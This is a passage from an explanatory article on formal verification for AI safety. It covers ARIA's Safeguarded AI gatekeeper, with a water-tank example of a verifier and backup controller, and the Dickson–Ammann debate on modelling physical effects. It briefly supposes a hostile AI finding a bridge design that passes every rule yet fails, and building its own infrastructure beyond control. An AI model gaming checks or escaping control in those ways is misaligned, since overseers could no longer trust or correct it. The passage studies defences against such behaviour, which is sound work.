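The commitment keeps the details private but prevents anyone from later substituting a different proof or changing the date. This makes it possible to hold someone responsible for the decision. That helps most when a mistake can be corrected, as when a tax office refunds an overpayment, and less when the harm can't be undone, as in a car crash.

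Avni and colleagues built working examples for tax, self-driving cars and explaining recommendations. They limit the method to rules that a program can decide, such as conditions on a car's movements over a fixed period. The method does not cover ordinary prose, and it cannot show that the inputs are genuine or that the rule is right.

### Safeguarded AI and the gatekeeper

A more ambitious proposal would certify actions by their effects in the physical world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts: a *world model*, which describes what an action could cause; a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable outcomes; and a *verifier*, which confirms that the AI's output meets the specification according to the world model. The British research agency ARIA set out to build such a system in its Safeguarded AI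 programme. It called the system a *gatekeeper*, an AI that would understand the consequences of another AI's actions and keep that AI within agreed limits.

Suppose an AI controls the flow of water into a tank, and the level must never exceed 100 cm. According to the world model, the AI can raise the level by at most 4 cm a minute. A simple backup controller can stop the inflow, but the level may rise by up to 6 cm before it does. The gatekeeper lets the AI continue for another minute only if the level is 90 cm or lower, because 90 + 4 + 6 = 100. Otherwise the backup takes over. The gatekeeper only has to confirm that the backup can still keep the tank safe, which it can do without evaluating the AI's plans.

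Ammann describes this kind of arrangement, in which a verifier confirms that a trusted controller could recover from the AI's next few actions. It suits systems such as power grids, where stopping the AI could be dangerous. However, the backup controller has to work, and it cannot make a secret private again once the AI has published it.

The programme has since changed direction. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann reports that AI has advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become "less likely". The programme moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building tools that let large numbers of AI agents write formal models and proofs. It is due to end in late 2027.

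According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, the agency cancelled a planned funding call for physical systems, but existing projects of that kind will run to their scheduled end. It is putting £22 million into eight projects on proofs for widely used software and hardware. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

Verified software has a good record. Ammann cites HACMS, an American defence programme in which formally verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers. One of the systems was a manned helicopter. As AI takes over more of the proving, Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions, so the programme is also working on ways for people to examine them.

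### Whether anyone can model the physical world

Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that strong proofs about the physical effects of AI are out of reach in the near term. A proof applies to symbols, and a symbolic model of the world is only an approximation. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to show that the software would not fail because of its own bugs. Their proofs did not cover the landing itself or a faulty transistor in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk in Mars missions, roughly half of which have failed. By these figures, perfect software would reduce a 50% chance of failure only to about 40%.

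Biology is harder still. In Dickson's view, proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect proof about a DNA-making machine, a buyer would have to confirm that the physical machine matches the one in the proof.

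Ammann replies that a model does not have to be exact if it errs on the side of caution. The gatekeeper for the tank needs only an upper limit on how fast the water can rise, such as 4 cm a minute, and not a prediction of its level. Ammann suggests showing that a virus cannot infect people by comparing each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and checking that no combination could let the virus in. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it would not require simulating a whole body. For the machine on the bench, Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware.

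The biological test covers only one danger. Dickson notes that someone could also insert harmful DNA directly into human cells with a gene-editing tool. Even this narrow test may be far off. Hatfield-Dodds thinks proofs about the effects of DNA would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A commenter on Dickson's post argued more modestly that a machine could provably refuse to make certain known pathogens. That guarantee is much easier to specify, but it does not protect against new pathogens.

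In the comments on Ammann's reply, a critic called it "risible" to claim that useful cautious models are feasible, and argued that watching for surprises would be pointless if the guarantee were real. But the guarantee depends on the model, so it makes sense to watch for signs that the model is wrong. Suppose a storm raises the tank's level from 88 to 95 cm in one minute, which the model rules out. The gatekeeper can call in the backup at once, but the level may still reach 101 cm. Watching the tank reduces the harm from a bad model but doesn't restore the guarantee.

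The two sides disagree less about where proofs are worth having. Ammann does not expect them to work for chatbots or for outcomes that depend on what particular people do. Dickson thinks that verifying code will be important as AI takes over infrastructure such as power plants and water treatment. Dickson accepted that AI would help to write proofs, but saw much less evidence that it would help to build the models. The AI-written proofs of 2026 bear out the first expectation but do not settle whether AI will help to build the models.

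### Proofs about designs and code

In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, who has written with Tegmark on provably safe systems, answered Dickson with the example of bridges. Engineers have no complete model of a bridge and its surroundings, but they have design rules that have turned out to be reliable. An AI that designs a bridge can also supply a formal proof that the design follows those rules, and anyone can check the proof.

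The proof would save engineers a lot of checking, but they trust the rules because the rules have worked for bridges whose designers wanted them to stand. A hostile AI could search for a design that follows every rule and still fails, for example under a combination of wind and traffic that any sensible engineer would have allowed for. So engineers would have to review the rules with a hostile designer in mind, or limit the AI to types of bridge they already know well.

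Proofs about software avoid some of these difficulties, because a program's behaviour is much easier to describe exactly than a bridge's. Another commenter on Dickson's post said such proofs could establish, for example, that a program has no overflows like the one in the company's server, or that it never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. The commenter doubted that anyone could prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database. Even stating that requirement exactly would mean describing every system the program might contact.

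The proof therefore protects the company's server better than it protects others from the server. If the compiler and the machine work correctly, no message can make the server write outside its space, even one from the AI that wrote the patch. Omohundro wants to protect infrastructure from hostile AI in this way. Someone in the discussion replied that this is a partial solution at best, because a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure elsewhere.
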